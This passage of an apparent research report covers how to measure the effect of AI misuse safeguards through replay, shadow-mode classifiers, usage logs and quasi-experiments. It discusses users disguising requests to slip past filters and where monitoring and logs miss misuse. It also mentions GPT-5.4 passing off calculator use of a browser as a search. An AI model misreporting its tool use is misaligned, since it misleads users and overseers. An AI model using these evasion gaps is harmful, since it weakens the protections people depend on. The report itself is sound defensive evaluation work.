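OpenAI has used replay to test new models, though not to isolate a safeguard's effect. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and used another model to check that answer for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After the release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

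According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. For example, GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 answers, 21 times as often as predicted.

Williams and colleagues traced the source of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own users and comparing the results with what GPT-5.4 had actually done for them. Because the model and the source of the prompts were the same, any systematic difference meant that the replay did not reproduce the real system. This failure accounted for most of the largest errors. A company replaying prompts through a filter could run the same check by replaying them with the filter off. If that doesn't reproduce the recorded rate of harmful outputs, the input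 was incomplete or the system has changed, and the result with the filter on is also doubtful.

They also compared how GPT-5.4 performed on prompts from users of the older GPT-5.2 and on prompts from its own users. In causal notation, this compares Y(1, B(0)) with Y(1, B(1)), as in a natural indirect effect. If the replay had reproduced the real system perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

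This suggests that changes in what people asked mattered less than flaws in the replay, but it doesn't cleanly measure adaptation. Nobody assigned the two models at random. The prompts came from different months, so they also reflect news, seasons and new features, and the conversations contained earlier answers from different models. Users also had less reason to change their prompts than they would after a filter blocked them. OpenAI lists users' adaptation to a new model as a major concern about the method.

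Williams and colleagues regenerated only one answer per conversation because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the predictions in early experiments. That result may not hold for safeguards. Two versions of GPT-5 usually give similar answers, so a user's next message would often make sense after either, but a block and a full answer differ much more.

Replaying a random sample of prompts has trouble measuring rare misuse. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If people ask for help with a weapon once in a million messages, a random sample of a million contains about one such request. A company could instead replay every prompt that looks remotely suspicious and weight the results to match ordinary traffic. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and people who had not let OpenAI use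 their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime has good reason to use temporary chats or withhold their data.

An AI agent's full input is harder to record because it includes files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and used a third model to tell real continuations from simulated ones. When the imitating model had no extra information, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only copies of network services.

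Outsiders can replay prompts too, but OpenAI says in a companion post that they generally can't get companies' private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 public conversations from WildChat instead, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat estimates are still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common. WildChat is less suited to estimating a safeguard's natural direct effect, because its users had already met refusals.

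### Shadow mode

A company can also run a new classifier on live traffic and record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This is called shadow mode, and it amounts to replaying prompts as people write them. The input is complete, the system has had no time to change, and users can't adapt to the classifier because it doesn't affect the responses they get.

Anthropic tested a classifier that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage that uses more. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The first stage uses the model's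 internal activity while the model is writing. An ordinary transcript doesn't contain that activity, so a later replay would have to reconstruct it.

For a filter that simply blocks, the natural direct effect is easy to write down. Let F be 1 if the classifier flags an exchange and 0 if not. With the filter on, a harmful output survives only if F = 0, so Y(1, B(0)) = Y(0, B(0)) × (1 − F), and the direct effect is

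−E[Y(0, B(0)) × F].

In words, it is minus the share of exchanges that are both harmful and flagged by the classifier. The flag rate also includes harmless exchanges. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 500 exchanges in a million. Suppose 300 of the million have harmful outputs. The classifier would cut harmful outputs by 80% if it flagged 240 of those, but by only 10% if it flagged 30. Cunningham and colleagues use the flag rate to show that the classifier rarely gets in the way of ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the classifier prevents. To measure that, someone has to judge which outputs are harmful, including those the classifier missed.

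Shadow mode doesn't solve the problem of later turns. Because it blocks nothing, the user in the malicious software example would carry on and could trigger several flags, whereas a real filter would have stopped the conversation at the first flag. If another filter was already active, users had adapted to that one, so the estimate covers only what the new classifier would add. For a filter that passes requests to a weaker model, the company would also have to generate the weaker model's answer in the background and judge whether it was harmful.

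Shadow mode also lets harmful answers through. This is easy to justify for an untested classifier that would otherwise not be running, but harder to justify for a working filter that is switched to shadow mode just to collect prompts from people who face no safeguard.

Anthropic once accidentally collected prompts written with a safeguard turned off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, which shadow mode would have kept on, but the transcripts survived.

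Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

Running the same transcripts through the classifiers would show what the classifiers would have blocked and would not require modeling how anyone adapted to them. But the result would describe contractors doing paid work, many of whom were instructed to ask for dangerous things. If the 62 transcripts contained no real misuse, the classifiers had almost none to prevent in this group, so their direct effect on misuse would be close to zero however well they worked.

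## Do usage logs record what the estimate needs?

Replay and shadow mode both start from a company's usage logs, as would most other attempts to estimate a safeguard's direct effect from ordinary traffic. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs to detect abuse of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. These logs can contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. They can therefore provide some information about the safeguard, users' behaviour and misuse, but the record of each has gaps that can bias the estimate.

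| What the estimate needs | What a log usually has | What it lacks | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard (A) | Blocks, flags and error codes | Who would have faced the safeguard, and what they would have seen | Record every assignment and notice |
| Behaviour (B) | The text and time of each prompt | Whether a request is disguised | Check a sample of labels by hand |
| Misuse (Y) | Answers and classifier verdicts | Harmful answers the classifier missed | Grade a random sample independently |
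| Background (X) | The account's history | Intent, and the person's other accounts | Use records from before the safeguard and link accounts |

### Who had the safeguard

A log records when a filter acted, but the estimate also requires data on users who had the filter and never triggered it. A company should therefore store which version of the safeguard applied to each account at each moment, and which notice the user would have seen.

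The safeguard a user faces can also depend on what other people do. Businesses that use OpenAI's cybersecurity models can attach an identifier to each of their end users. OpenAI may then suspend only the user whose activity looks suspicious. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, so someone can lose access because of a colleague. OpenAI also applies extra checks to individual requests from businesses that don't let it store their prompts, so customers missing from the logs face a different safeguard from those in them.

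### Counting misuse with the classifier that blocks it

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot for harmful help, and without a filter it helps all of them. A classifier flags 90% of plain harmful requests and 20% of disguised ones, and never flags a harmless request. The number of people who disguise their requests rises from 10 without the filter to 60 with it. The company uses the same classifier to block requests and to count harmful outputs. When the filter is off, the classifier runs in shadow mode, where it blocks nothing.

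| | Actual harmful outputs | Classifier's count |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 83 |
| Filter on, behaviour unchanged | 17 | 0 |
| Filter on, users adapt | 52 | 0 |

The count is zero whenever the filter is on, because the classifier has already blocked every request it recognises and can't count the disguised requests it missed. The company would therefore estimate the total effect at −83, when it is really −48. Its estimate of the direct effect would also be −83, which happens to be correct. Because the two estimates match, the company would conclude that adaptation made no difference, although it added 35 harmful outputs.

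Counting flagged requests doesn't help, because the count can fall even when nobody stops asking. Here it falls 42%, from 83 to 48, although all 100 people still asked.

The best remedy is to have people or a different AI model grade a random sample of exchanges from both groups, including exchanges the classifier did not flag. The graders shouldn't know whether the classifier flagged an exchange or which group it came from. They should also judge the answer more than the request, since malicious code is equally harmful however the user asked for it.

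Harmful answers are rare, so, as with replay, the company should sample suspicious exchanges more heavily and weight the results. It can estimate the total as

Σ over graded exchanges of Yᵢ / πᵢ,

where Yᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and πᵢ is the chance that exchange i entered the sample. Suppose 10,000 of a million exchanges look slightly suspicious. Graders read 1,000 of those and find 60 harmful answers, then read 9,900 of the other 990,000 and find 2. Each of the 60 stands for 10 exchanges and each of the 2 stands for 100, so the estimated total is 600 + 200 = 800. The second part is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 720. But the company can't leave it out, because that is where the most successful disguises are.

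Graders also make mistakes. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, cite earlier work showing that random errors in a yes-or-no outcome move the estimated effect toward zero. If graders missed a fifth of the harmful outputs in the example, they would find 80 without the filter and about 42 with it. The difference would be −38 instead of −48, though the proportional fall would still be 48%. If graders miss more harm in disguised exchanges than in plain ones, they will miss a larger share of it in the filtered group, and the filter will look more effective than it is.

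Usage logs don't record harm in the world, because they contain the code that the chatbot wrote but not what the user did with it. A company could look for matching reports from victims or the police, but many victims will never know that a chatbot was involved.

### Telling disguised requests from plain ones

An analyst has to infer from the text whether a request is disguised. For example, a request for a program that scans a network could come from an attacker or from someone who maintains the network.

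Gonçalves and colleagues cite a result by Ogburn and VanderWeele about such errors. If the mediator has two values and the labels are wrong at random, the estimated natural direct effect falls between the true natural direct effect and the total effect. "At random" means that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true behaviour, not on whether the user had the safeguard or whether the request succeeded.

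In the earlier example of a filter that people learn to evade, the natural direct effect was −0.415 and the total effect was −0.29. Suppose an analyst correctly labels 80% of disguised requests and 90% of plain ones. The analyst then labels 17% of requests as disguised without the filter, when the true share is 10%, and 52% with it, when the true share is 60%. With the filter on, requests labelled disguised succeed 28.1% of the time and those labelled plain 11.25%. The mediation formula gives

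0.17 × 0.281 + 0.83 × 0.1125 − 0.49 = −0.349,

which is between the two true effects. If the analyst labelled requests by tossing a coin, both labels would have a success rate of 20% and the formula would return the total effect.

A company that knows the total effect from a randomised trial can therefore tell the direction of the error. Here the estimate is further from zero than the total effect, so the true direct effect must be at least 0.349. This conclusion still depends on the mediation formula's other assumptions.

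The direction of the error also depends on the method of analysis. In *Statistical Methods for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Valeri (2012) simulated a yes-or-no outcome and analysed it with logistic regression, a standard model for such outcomes. The estimated direct effect was too small, although the general result implies that it should have been too large. Wrong labels had changed the shape of the relationships between the variables, so the regression no longer fitted them.

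Valeri also found that, if the treatment and mediator don't interact, wrongly labelling people as having a rare trait matters more than missing people who have it. Disguised requests are probably rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 is disguised and an analyst mislabels 1% of the plain ones, the analyst will label about ten plain requests "disguised" for every request that really is.

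Labeling errors that aren't random can push the estimate outside the range. Suppose the analyst labels every request correctly when there is no filter, but mistakes half of the successful disguises for plain requests when there is one, because the best disguises fool both the filter and the analyst. The estimate is then −0.27, closer to zero than even the total effect.

If the company checks some labels by hand, it can estimate the error rates and correct for them. The true share of disguised requests is

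(share labelled disguised − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

This gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10% without the filter and (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 60% with it. Applying the same correction to successful requests recovers the true success rates and therefore the direct effect of −0.415. The company should check labels separately in the two groups, and among successes and failures, to see whether the errors are random.

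Hand-checkers can't always recognise a disguise either. Hochstedler Webb and Wells estimate the error rates without hand-checked labels, using recorded traits that affect how often a label is wrong. For a filter, prompt length might be such a trait. They assume the labels are better than chance, meaning that the rates of correct labels for the two true values add up to more than 1. However, their model doesn't let the error rates depend on the outcome, so it would not fix the problem of the best disguises. Valeri's simpler option is to repeat the analysis under several assumed error rates. In a study of mothers' age and premature birth, Valeri tried detection rates from 80% to 99% for pre-eclampsia, the mediator.

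When there are no data on behaviour, Gonçalves and colleagues suggest looking at an outcome that the vaccine can't affect directly. If vaccinated people catch more of some other respiratory disease, and nothing else explains the difference, they have probably been meeting more people. Similarly, a company that randomises who gets a new hacking filter could count fraud requests, which the filter doesn't screen. A difference between the groups would show that the filter had changed behaviour. It wouldn't prove that people had also changed how they ask for hacking help, because the change might be limited to fraud requests.

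### People who disappear from the log

A user whose prompts stop may have given up, switched to another system, opened a new account or been locked out. OpenAI's restrictions on suspicious cybersecurity activity can last seven days, so a week without prompts can result from the safeguard rather than the user's choice.

Users who stay have complete records, but comparing only those users can make a filter that reduces misuse appear to increase it. Suppose each group in a trial has 100 determined misusers, who get 10 harmful outputs a month without the filter, and 900 casual users, who get one each. The average without the filter is 1.9 per user. The filter halves everyone's harmful outputs, and its notice drives away 800 of the casual users. The remaining 200 users get 550 harmful outputs, or 2.75 each. Comparing only those who stayed would show a 45% increase in misuse per user, even though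 the filter halved misuse for each of them and total harmful outputs fell by 71%.

If the 100 determined users leave instead, the average among those who stay is 0.5. The filter then seems to have reduced misuse by 74%, even though the worst misusers may be continuing elsewhere.

Comparing only the users who stay biases the estimate, because the safeguard causes some users to leave. The filtered users who stay are then a different mix of people from the unfiltered users who stay, even if the company assigned the filter at random. The company should therefore analyse everyone in the group to which it first assigned them, including those who leave. A person who leaves gets no more harmful outputs from this system, so zero is the correct count of those outputs after they leave.

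Assuming that users who leave do no harm elsewhere is only a guess. If 200 of 1,000 filtered users leave and 30 of the other 800 do harm, the total number who do harm could be anywhere from 30 to 230. Following up some of the people who left would narrow this range, but those who went on to misuse another system have little reason to answer honestly.

Duplicate accounts cause a different error. Someone who is banned for misuse and returns under a new name looks, in the logs, like one person who stopped and another who just arrived. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists coordination across accounts among the risks that are hard to see in a single interaction.

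These accounts can also spoil a randomised trial. Suppose 200 misusers have two accounts each and send five harmful requests a week from each. The company gives a random half of all accounts a filter that blocks 50% of harmful requests. About 100 of these people will have one filtered and one unfiltered account. If they move all their requests to the unfiltered one, the unfiltered accounts will produce about 1,500 harmful outputs a week and the filtered ones about 250. The filter then appears to prevent 83% of misuse, although it blocks only half of the harmful requests it receives.

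Companies can reduce this problem by linking accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, and assigning them to the same group. OpenAI recommends that businesses building on its models send a stable identifier for each end user. But a person who uses two businesses' apps may have two identifiers, and a family that shares a computer may look like one person.

### Measuring intent

Intent is the most important background variable that a log lacks, and past flags or bans are only a partial substitute. In the earlier trial with 200 malicious and 800 curious users, the mediation formula gave a direct effect of −88 instead of the correct −60 because the company couldn't tell the two types apart. Suppose past flags identify half of the malicious users and none of the curious ones, and that flagged and unflagged malicious users behave alike. Applying the formula separately to each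 group then gives −30 for flagged users and about −45 for unflagged users. The total is about −75, which removes about half of the bias.

Real flags would do worse because they also mark innocent people. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work. A person's history of flags may therefore partly reflect their job. OpenAI also says that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. A new account with one or two prompts therefore gives an analyst almost no evidence of intent.

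People's stated purposes are easier to collect but less trustworthy. OpenAI notes that bad actors may disguise threats as routine research. A stated purpose can also be a response to the safeguard, as when the hacker gave Gemini an innocent reason after it refused. Such a purpose belongs in B, the user's behaviour. An analyst who includes it in X, the background variables, will compare people after some have already adapted. Only purposes stated before the safeguard began are safe to use in X.

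Verified identity might be more reliable. OpenAI reviews people and organisations before giving them access to some cybersecurity models. Passing such a review is decent evidence of a legitimate purpose, but most people who haven't passed one never applied, so we can infer little about their intentions.

### When users teach each other

Most of the calculations so far assume that one user's safeguard doesn't affect another user's behaviour or misuse. That assumption fails when users share workarounds online. Statisticians call effects of this kind interference, and they are common in infectious disease, where one person's vaccine can protect someone else.

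*Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* (Halloran, Auranen and colleagues, 2017) describes four effects that researchers define by comparing a community where some people are vaccinated with one where nobody is. For a filter, suppose half the users in the first community have it, and their average misuse is 0.20. The other half don't have it, but 30% of them disguise their requests because they have read about the filter, so their average is 0.47. In the second community, nobody has the filter and the average is 0.49.

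| Name | Comparison | Filter example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Filtered and unfiltered users in the first community | 0.20 − 0.47 = −0.27 |
| Indirect effect | Unfiltered users in the first community and users in the second | 0.47 − 0.49 = −0.02 |
| Total effect | Filtered users in the first community and users in the second | 0.20 − 0.49 = −0.29 |
| Overall effect | Everyone in the first community and everyone in the second | 0.335 − 0.49 = −0.155 |

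"Direct effect" here means the effect of a person's own treatment while other people's treatment stays the same. It includes any change in that person's behaviour, so it differs from the natural direct effect, which is −0.415 in this example. A company that looks to vaccine research for guidance could easily confuse the two.

Interference also makes the natural direct effect ambiguous, because "behaviour without the safeguard" could mean that nobody has the safeguard or that only this user lacks it. Gonçalves and colleagues define a version that holds everyone else's vaccination fixed, and note that a person's behaviour might also depend on the group's vaccination. In the filter example, the effect is −0.415 if nobody else has the filter. If half of the community has it, 30% of unfiltered users disguise their requests, and the effect is 0.125 − 0.47 = −0.345.

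Spillovers can harm or protect other people. Halloran and colleagues point out that bednets may divert mosquitoes to the users' neighbours, while nets treated with insecticide kill mosquitoes and so protect them. A filtered user might similarly ask a friend with an unfiltered account to send a request, which would raise misuse in the comparison group and make the filter look more effective than it is.

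Researchers can measure these effects with a two-stage design. They first randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose who in each group gets the treatment. This would be useful for studying a filter because a workaround is more useful when more people need it. Suppose 30% of filtered users disguise their requests in a small pilot, but 60% do once everyone has the filter. Misuse falls by 0.365 in the pilot but by only 0.29 after the full launch.

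Assigning the safeguard by group works only if users mostly share workarounds within their own group. Employees of one company or students at one university make reasonable groups, but a workaround posted on a public forum can reach all of them. Countries or language communities might be better separated, but there are few of them, and they differ in many other ways.

Larger groups also make a trial less precise, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

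1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 100 organisations of 200 users each and a correlation of 0.02 between users in the same organisation, the 20,000 users provide as much information as about 4,000 independent ones. Because misuse is rare, this loss of information could make the trial useless. Halloran and colleagues recommend simulating such trials beforehand to choose the size and number of groups.

### What companies may keep

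Companies may soon delete much of the data these remedies need. OpenAI keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. If a company with this policy launched a filter on 1 June and decided on 15 July to study it, the prompts from before the launch would normally be gone, and with them B(0) and the best evidence about each user's intent. The company could avoid much of this problem, and keep less private text, if it decided before the launch what to measure and saved only the necessary labels and counts.

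Some customers' prompts never enter the logs. OpenAI lets approved businesses choose Zero Data Retention, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This gives Anthropic more complete data, but OpenAI says such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations. If those organisations choose another provider, the requirement changes which customers appear in Anthropic's logs.

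OpenAI's other arrangements preserve different parts of the evidence:

- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep and read content that its classifiers flag. Successful disguises are missing, so graders can't use this content to estimate how many the classifiers missed.
- **Private Retention** keeps encrypted copies of flagged content and may keep a sample of other requests. People at OpenAI can't normally read them, but automated systems can. A second AI model could in principle grade the sample, though nobody at OpenAI could check its verdicts.
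- **Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing** leaves the content on storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert.

With the last arrangement, a company could still compare the number of alerts between randomised groups. But it would again be counting misuse with its own detector, and only the customer could look for misuse the detector had missed.

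### What outside researchers can get

Outside researchers have much less information. The public collections that Kireyev used contain real conversations, model names and risk scores, but not the provider's internal flags, account bans or a record of which safeguards each user faced. WildChat's IP addresses can link some conversations, but they can also make strangers on one network look like the same user, or make one person who switches networks look like two.

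Publishing more data would improve these links but also make people easier to identify. A conversation about someone's illness or employer can reveal who they are even without a name. It would be safer for researchers to write the analysis and for the company to run it on its own data and release only the totals. Outsiders would then depend on the company to label the data properly, so the agreement should also let an independent group grade a sample under strict privacy rules.

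Researchers could also run their own chatbot, as WildChat did. If they used a model whose weights anyone can download, they could randomise a filter, record every assignment and ask users for permission to publish. This would provide nearly all the information about the safeguard that ordinary public data lack. But few serious criminals are likely to agree to have their conversations published, so the results would describe curious users better than the people whom the strictest safeguards are meant to stop.

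## What can be estimated without a randomised comparison?

Companies often change a safeguard for everyone at once, which leaves no control group. A company that still has prompts from before the change can replay them to estimate the safeguard's direct effect on the model's outputs. If it has deleted them, or wants to know about harm in the world, it has to rely on whatever comparisons ordinary use provides.

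### Before and after

The simplest option is to compare misuse before and after the change. The difference is

after − before = total effect of the safeguard + effect of everything else that changed,

and the two rates alone can't separate the parts. With Claude Fable 5, a great deal else changed.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| 10–11 June | It made the hidden limit on AI development visible |
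| 12 June | It suspended the model for all users after the US government imposed export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| After 7 July | Subscribers needed usage credits to keep using it |
| 7 August | Anthropic announced a new biology classifier |

If hacking misuse fell from June to July, we couldn't say how much of the fall came from the new classifier. We would have about three days of data from before the suspension, all from people keen enough to try a model in its first week. When the model returned, Anthropic also invited security researchers to report ways around its safeguards, so some later attempts probably came from people it had encouraged to try. Requiring usage credits may have put off casual users. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one, which may have driven some programmers to other models.

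Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier introduced in August reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. That figure doesn't measure misuse, because many of the blocked questions were harmless. The fall after release may also have been different, because people who had stopped asking Fable 5 about biology could come back. Suppose there were 1,000 switches a day before the change. There would be 150 afterwards if people asked the same questions, but 300 if they asked twice as many, a fall of only 70%. The weaker model had also changed. In July, blocked cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5.

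### Staggered launches

A company can learn more by launching a safeguard on different platforms at different times. It then compares the change where the safeguard has arrived with the change over the same period where it hasn't. Suppose harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations fall from 50 to 30 on the first platform, and from 50 to 45 on a second platform that is still waiting. The estimate is

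(30 − 50) − (45 − 50) = −15.

When one platform adds a filter and a second does not, the difference between their changes in misuse is the filter's total effect on the first platform, provided that misuse on both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This also assumes that users don't switch platforms, because misusers who move to the second would make the filter look more effective than it is.

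Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products before it came back to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. The cloud platforms had no Fable 5 at all while they waited, so comparing them with Anthropic's own products would estimate the effect of having Fable 5, without separating the new classifier's effect from the model's. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first to US organisations that the government had approved, and these probably differed from the organisations that had to wait.

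Users' adaptation can also distort a staggered comparison. Suppose a filter immediately cuts misuse on one platform from 50 to 20, and misuse then climbs back to 30 as users learn to disguise their requests. If a second platform gets the filter during that climb, its misuse falls by 30 while misuse on the first rises by 10. Using the first platform as the control would give an effect of −40 instead of −30, so platforms that still lack the safeguard make better controls.

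If a company launches a filter without warning and users take time to adapt, the immediate fall of 30 is close to the direct effect, and the later fall of 20 is the total effect. As with a hidden filter, the early figure should count only each user's first harmful request. Anthropic announced its new cybersecurity classifier the day before Fable 5 returned, so users had some warning.

### Score thresholds

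Many filters score each message and usually act only when the score passes a threshold. Messages just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so comparing them provides a natural experiment, as did the random variation in refusals that Kireyev used.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments this way. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold from readers who kept the default settings. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned the commenters. Using these thresholds for the comparison avoided the need for a randomised trial, which would have meant leaving up comments that might hurt people.

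The score didn't settle every case, because user reports could also lead to deletion and other systems could prevent it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion.

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion would be −0.12 violations per user (−0.06 ÷ 0.5). The table gives the actual results for people with no recent violations.

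| Days after the comment | Change in later violations | Change in comments and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 | −4.55 |
| 14 | −0.144 | −5.72 |
| 21 | −0.196 | −3.95 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.192 | −1.99 (not significant) |

People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week, so a deletion roughly halved violations and cut posting by about a third. The drop in violations lasted, but the drop in posting faded. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. In short threads, other participants also broke the rules less often after a deletion.

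However, a "violation" here is a comment that Facebook's systems later hid or deleted. Someone who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have stopped making them. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, but these counts don't distinguish it from users getting better at avoiding detection.

Hiding comments had no significant effect, perhaps because commenters didn't notice. Comments near the lower threshold, which triggered hiding, were also milder, and this may have contributed to the result. Comments just below the deletion threshold could still be hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing.

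The study measures how one deletion changes behaviour among people who already use a moderated site. A chatbot company could use the same design to measure other effects by choosing a different outcome. Counting harmful outputs in the same exchange would give the direct effect of a block near the threshold, because the user has already written the request. Comparing the wording of users' later requests would give the effect on behaviour. Counting harmful outputs over the following month would give the total effect of one block.

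A blocked chatbot user can keep rewording a request until it scores just below the threshold, so users just below it would differ from those just above. Using only each person's first request near the threshold reduces this problem. The placement of the threshold is a harder problem. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5. Most people near such a threshold mean no harm, so comparing them would reveal little about how misusers respond.

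### Misuse that the safeguard doesn't target

The previous section suggested counting fraud requests to see whether a hacking filter changes behaviour. Researchers call such a measure a negative control outcome, which is an outcome the treatment can't affect directly. In *Using Non-Targeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation*, Etiévant (2026) uses one to estimate a natural direct effect without measuring behaviour.

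There are more than 100 types of human papillomavirus (HPV), and vaccines target only a few of them. The others also spread through sex. If vaccinated women catch more of the untargeted types than unvaccinated women do, the likely reason is that their sexual behaviour differs. They may have behaved differently before vaccination, or changed their behaviour afterwards because they felt protected.

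In this report's notation, let Y₁ be targeted infections, Y₂ untargeted infections and B behaviour after vaccination. Etiévant's model is

E[Y₁ | A, B] = c₁ × g(B) × r^A

E[Y₂ | A, B] = c₂ × g(B).

Here r is the direct effect as a ratio, so r = 0.5 means that the vaccine halves the risk for any given behaviour. The function g describes how behaviour affects risk, and it is the same in both lines. This is the proportionality assumption, which means that a change in behaviour that doubles the risk of targeted infections must also double the risk of untargeted ones.

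Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated women, the ratio for targeted infections is r multiplied by the difference in behaviour, and the ratio for untargeted infections is the difference in behaviour alone. Dividing one by the other leaves r:

direct ratio = (E[Y₁ | A=1] / E[Y₁ | A=0]) ÷ (E[Y₂ | A=1] / E[Y₂ | A=0]).

This removes both kinds of behavioural difference. In Etiévant's main simulations, standard methods were wrong by roughly 80% to 120% on a logarithmic scale, enough in some cases to make a protective vaccine look harmful. The new estimates were off by less than 4%, but the data were simulated to satisfy the proportionality assumption. In one scenario, the vaccine's direct effectiveness was 52%, which fell to 42% once behaviour had changed.

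Etiévant's method is easy to try on an AI filter, though Etiévant doesn't discuss AI. Suppose a company starts filtering hacking requests but not fraud requests, and independent graders count harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations.

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (filtered) | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Fraud (not filtered) | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

The direct ratio is 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.24. Hacking misuse fell by 70%, but the filter would have cut it by 76% if behaviour had stayed the same.

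The method also cancels some other changes. If harmless users leave, for example, both kinds of misuse make up a larger share of conversations, and dividing removes the increase. But the method can't recover the total effect on hacking, which is a ratio of 0.30 if fraud rose because the filter provoked people, and 0.24 if it rose because more criminals happened to join that month. In a randomised trial where people know what they received, any difference in who joined would be due to chance, so the 1.25 would measure the effect through behaviour.

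A precise estimate also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 conversations in each period, and treating the counts as independent, the 95% interval around 0.24 runs from about 0.10 to 0.57. With 100,000, it runs from about 0.18 to 0.32.

### Disguises break the proportionality assumption

A filter on hacking requests gives people a reason to disguise them, but not to disguise requests for help with fraud, which nothing blocks. Suppose attempts at both kinds of misuse rise by 25%, so hacking requests go from 40 to 50. The 40 earlier requests were all plain and all succeeded. Of the 50 later ones, 40 are plain and 10 are disguised. The filter lets through 10% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones, so there are 4 + 8 = 12 harmful outputs, the same number as in the table.

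If behaviour had stayed the same, 4 of the original 40 requests would have succeeded, so the true direct ratio is 0.10. The formula still gives 0.24 because the fraud figures reflect the rise in attempts but not the disguises. It therefore wrongly treats the disguises' success as a weakness in the filter's direct effect.

The model assumes that the vaccine reduces risk by the same proportion however a woman behaves. Etiévant finds it hard to imagine that HPV vaccination interacts with behaviour, and warns that the method would fail if it did. With filters, we should expect an interaction, because users disguise their requests to make the filter less effective.

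The formula can also overstate the filter's effect. Suppose the number and wording of hacking requests don't change, but some blocked users turn to fraud, producing the five extra fraud outputs. The true direct ratio is then 0.30. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a similar problem with vaccines, where some behaviour may affect only the untargeted infection.

The method is therefore best suited to safeguards that change how often people attempt misuse but not how they word their requests. Before relying on the result, a company could check a sample of successful hacking requests to see whether users had disguised them.

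Gonçalves and colleagues also mention negative control populations, which are groups of people who don't respond to a vaccine. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people in such a group have different infection rates, confounding or behaviour is a likely reason. For a filter, the group could be vetted security researchers who are exempt from it. If their rate of misuse changed when the filter launched, something other than blocking must have been the cause. Probably few vetted researchers are misusers, though, so this check might not detect much.

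### When no record of behaviour is accurate

*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate a natural direct effect when behaviour is hidden, using two imperfect records of it, called proxies.

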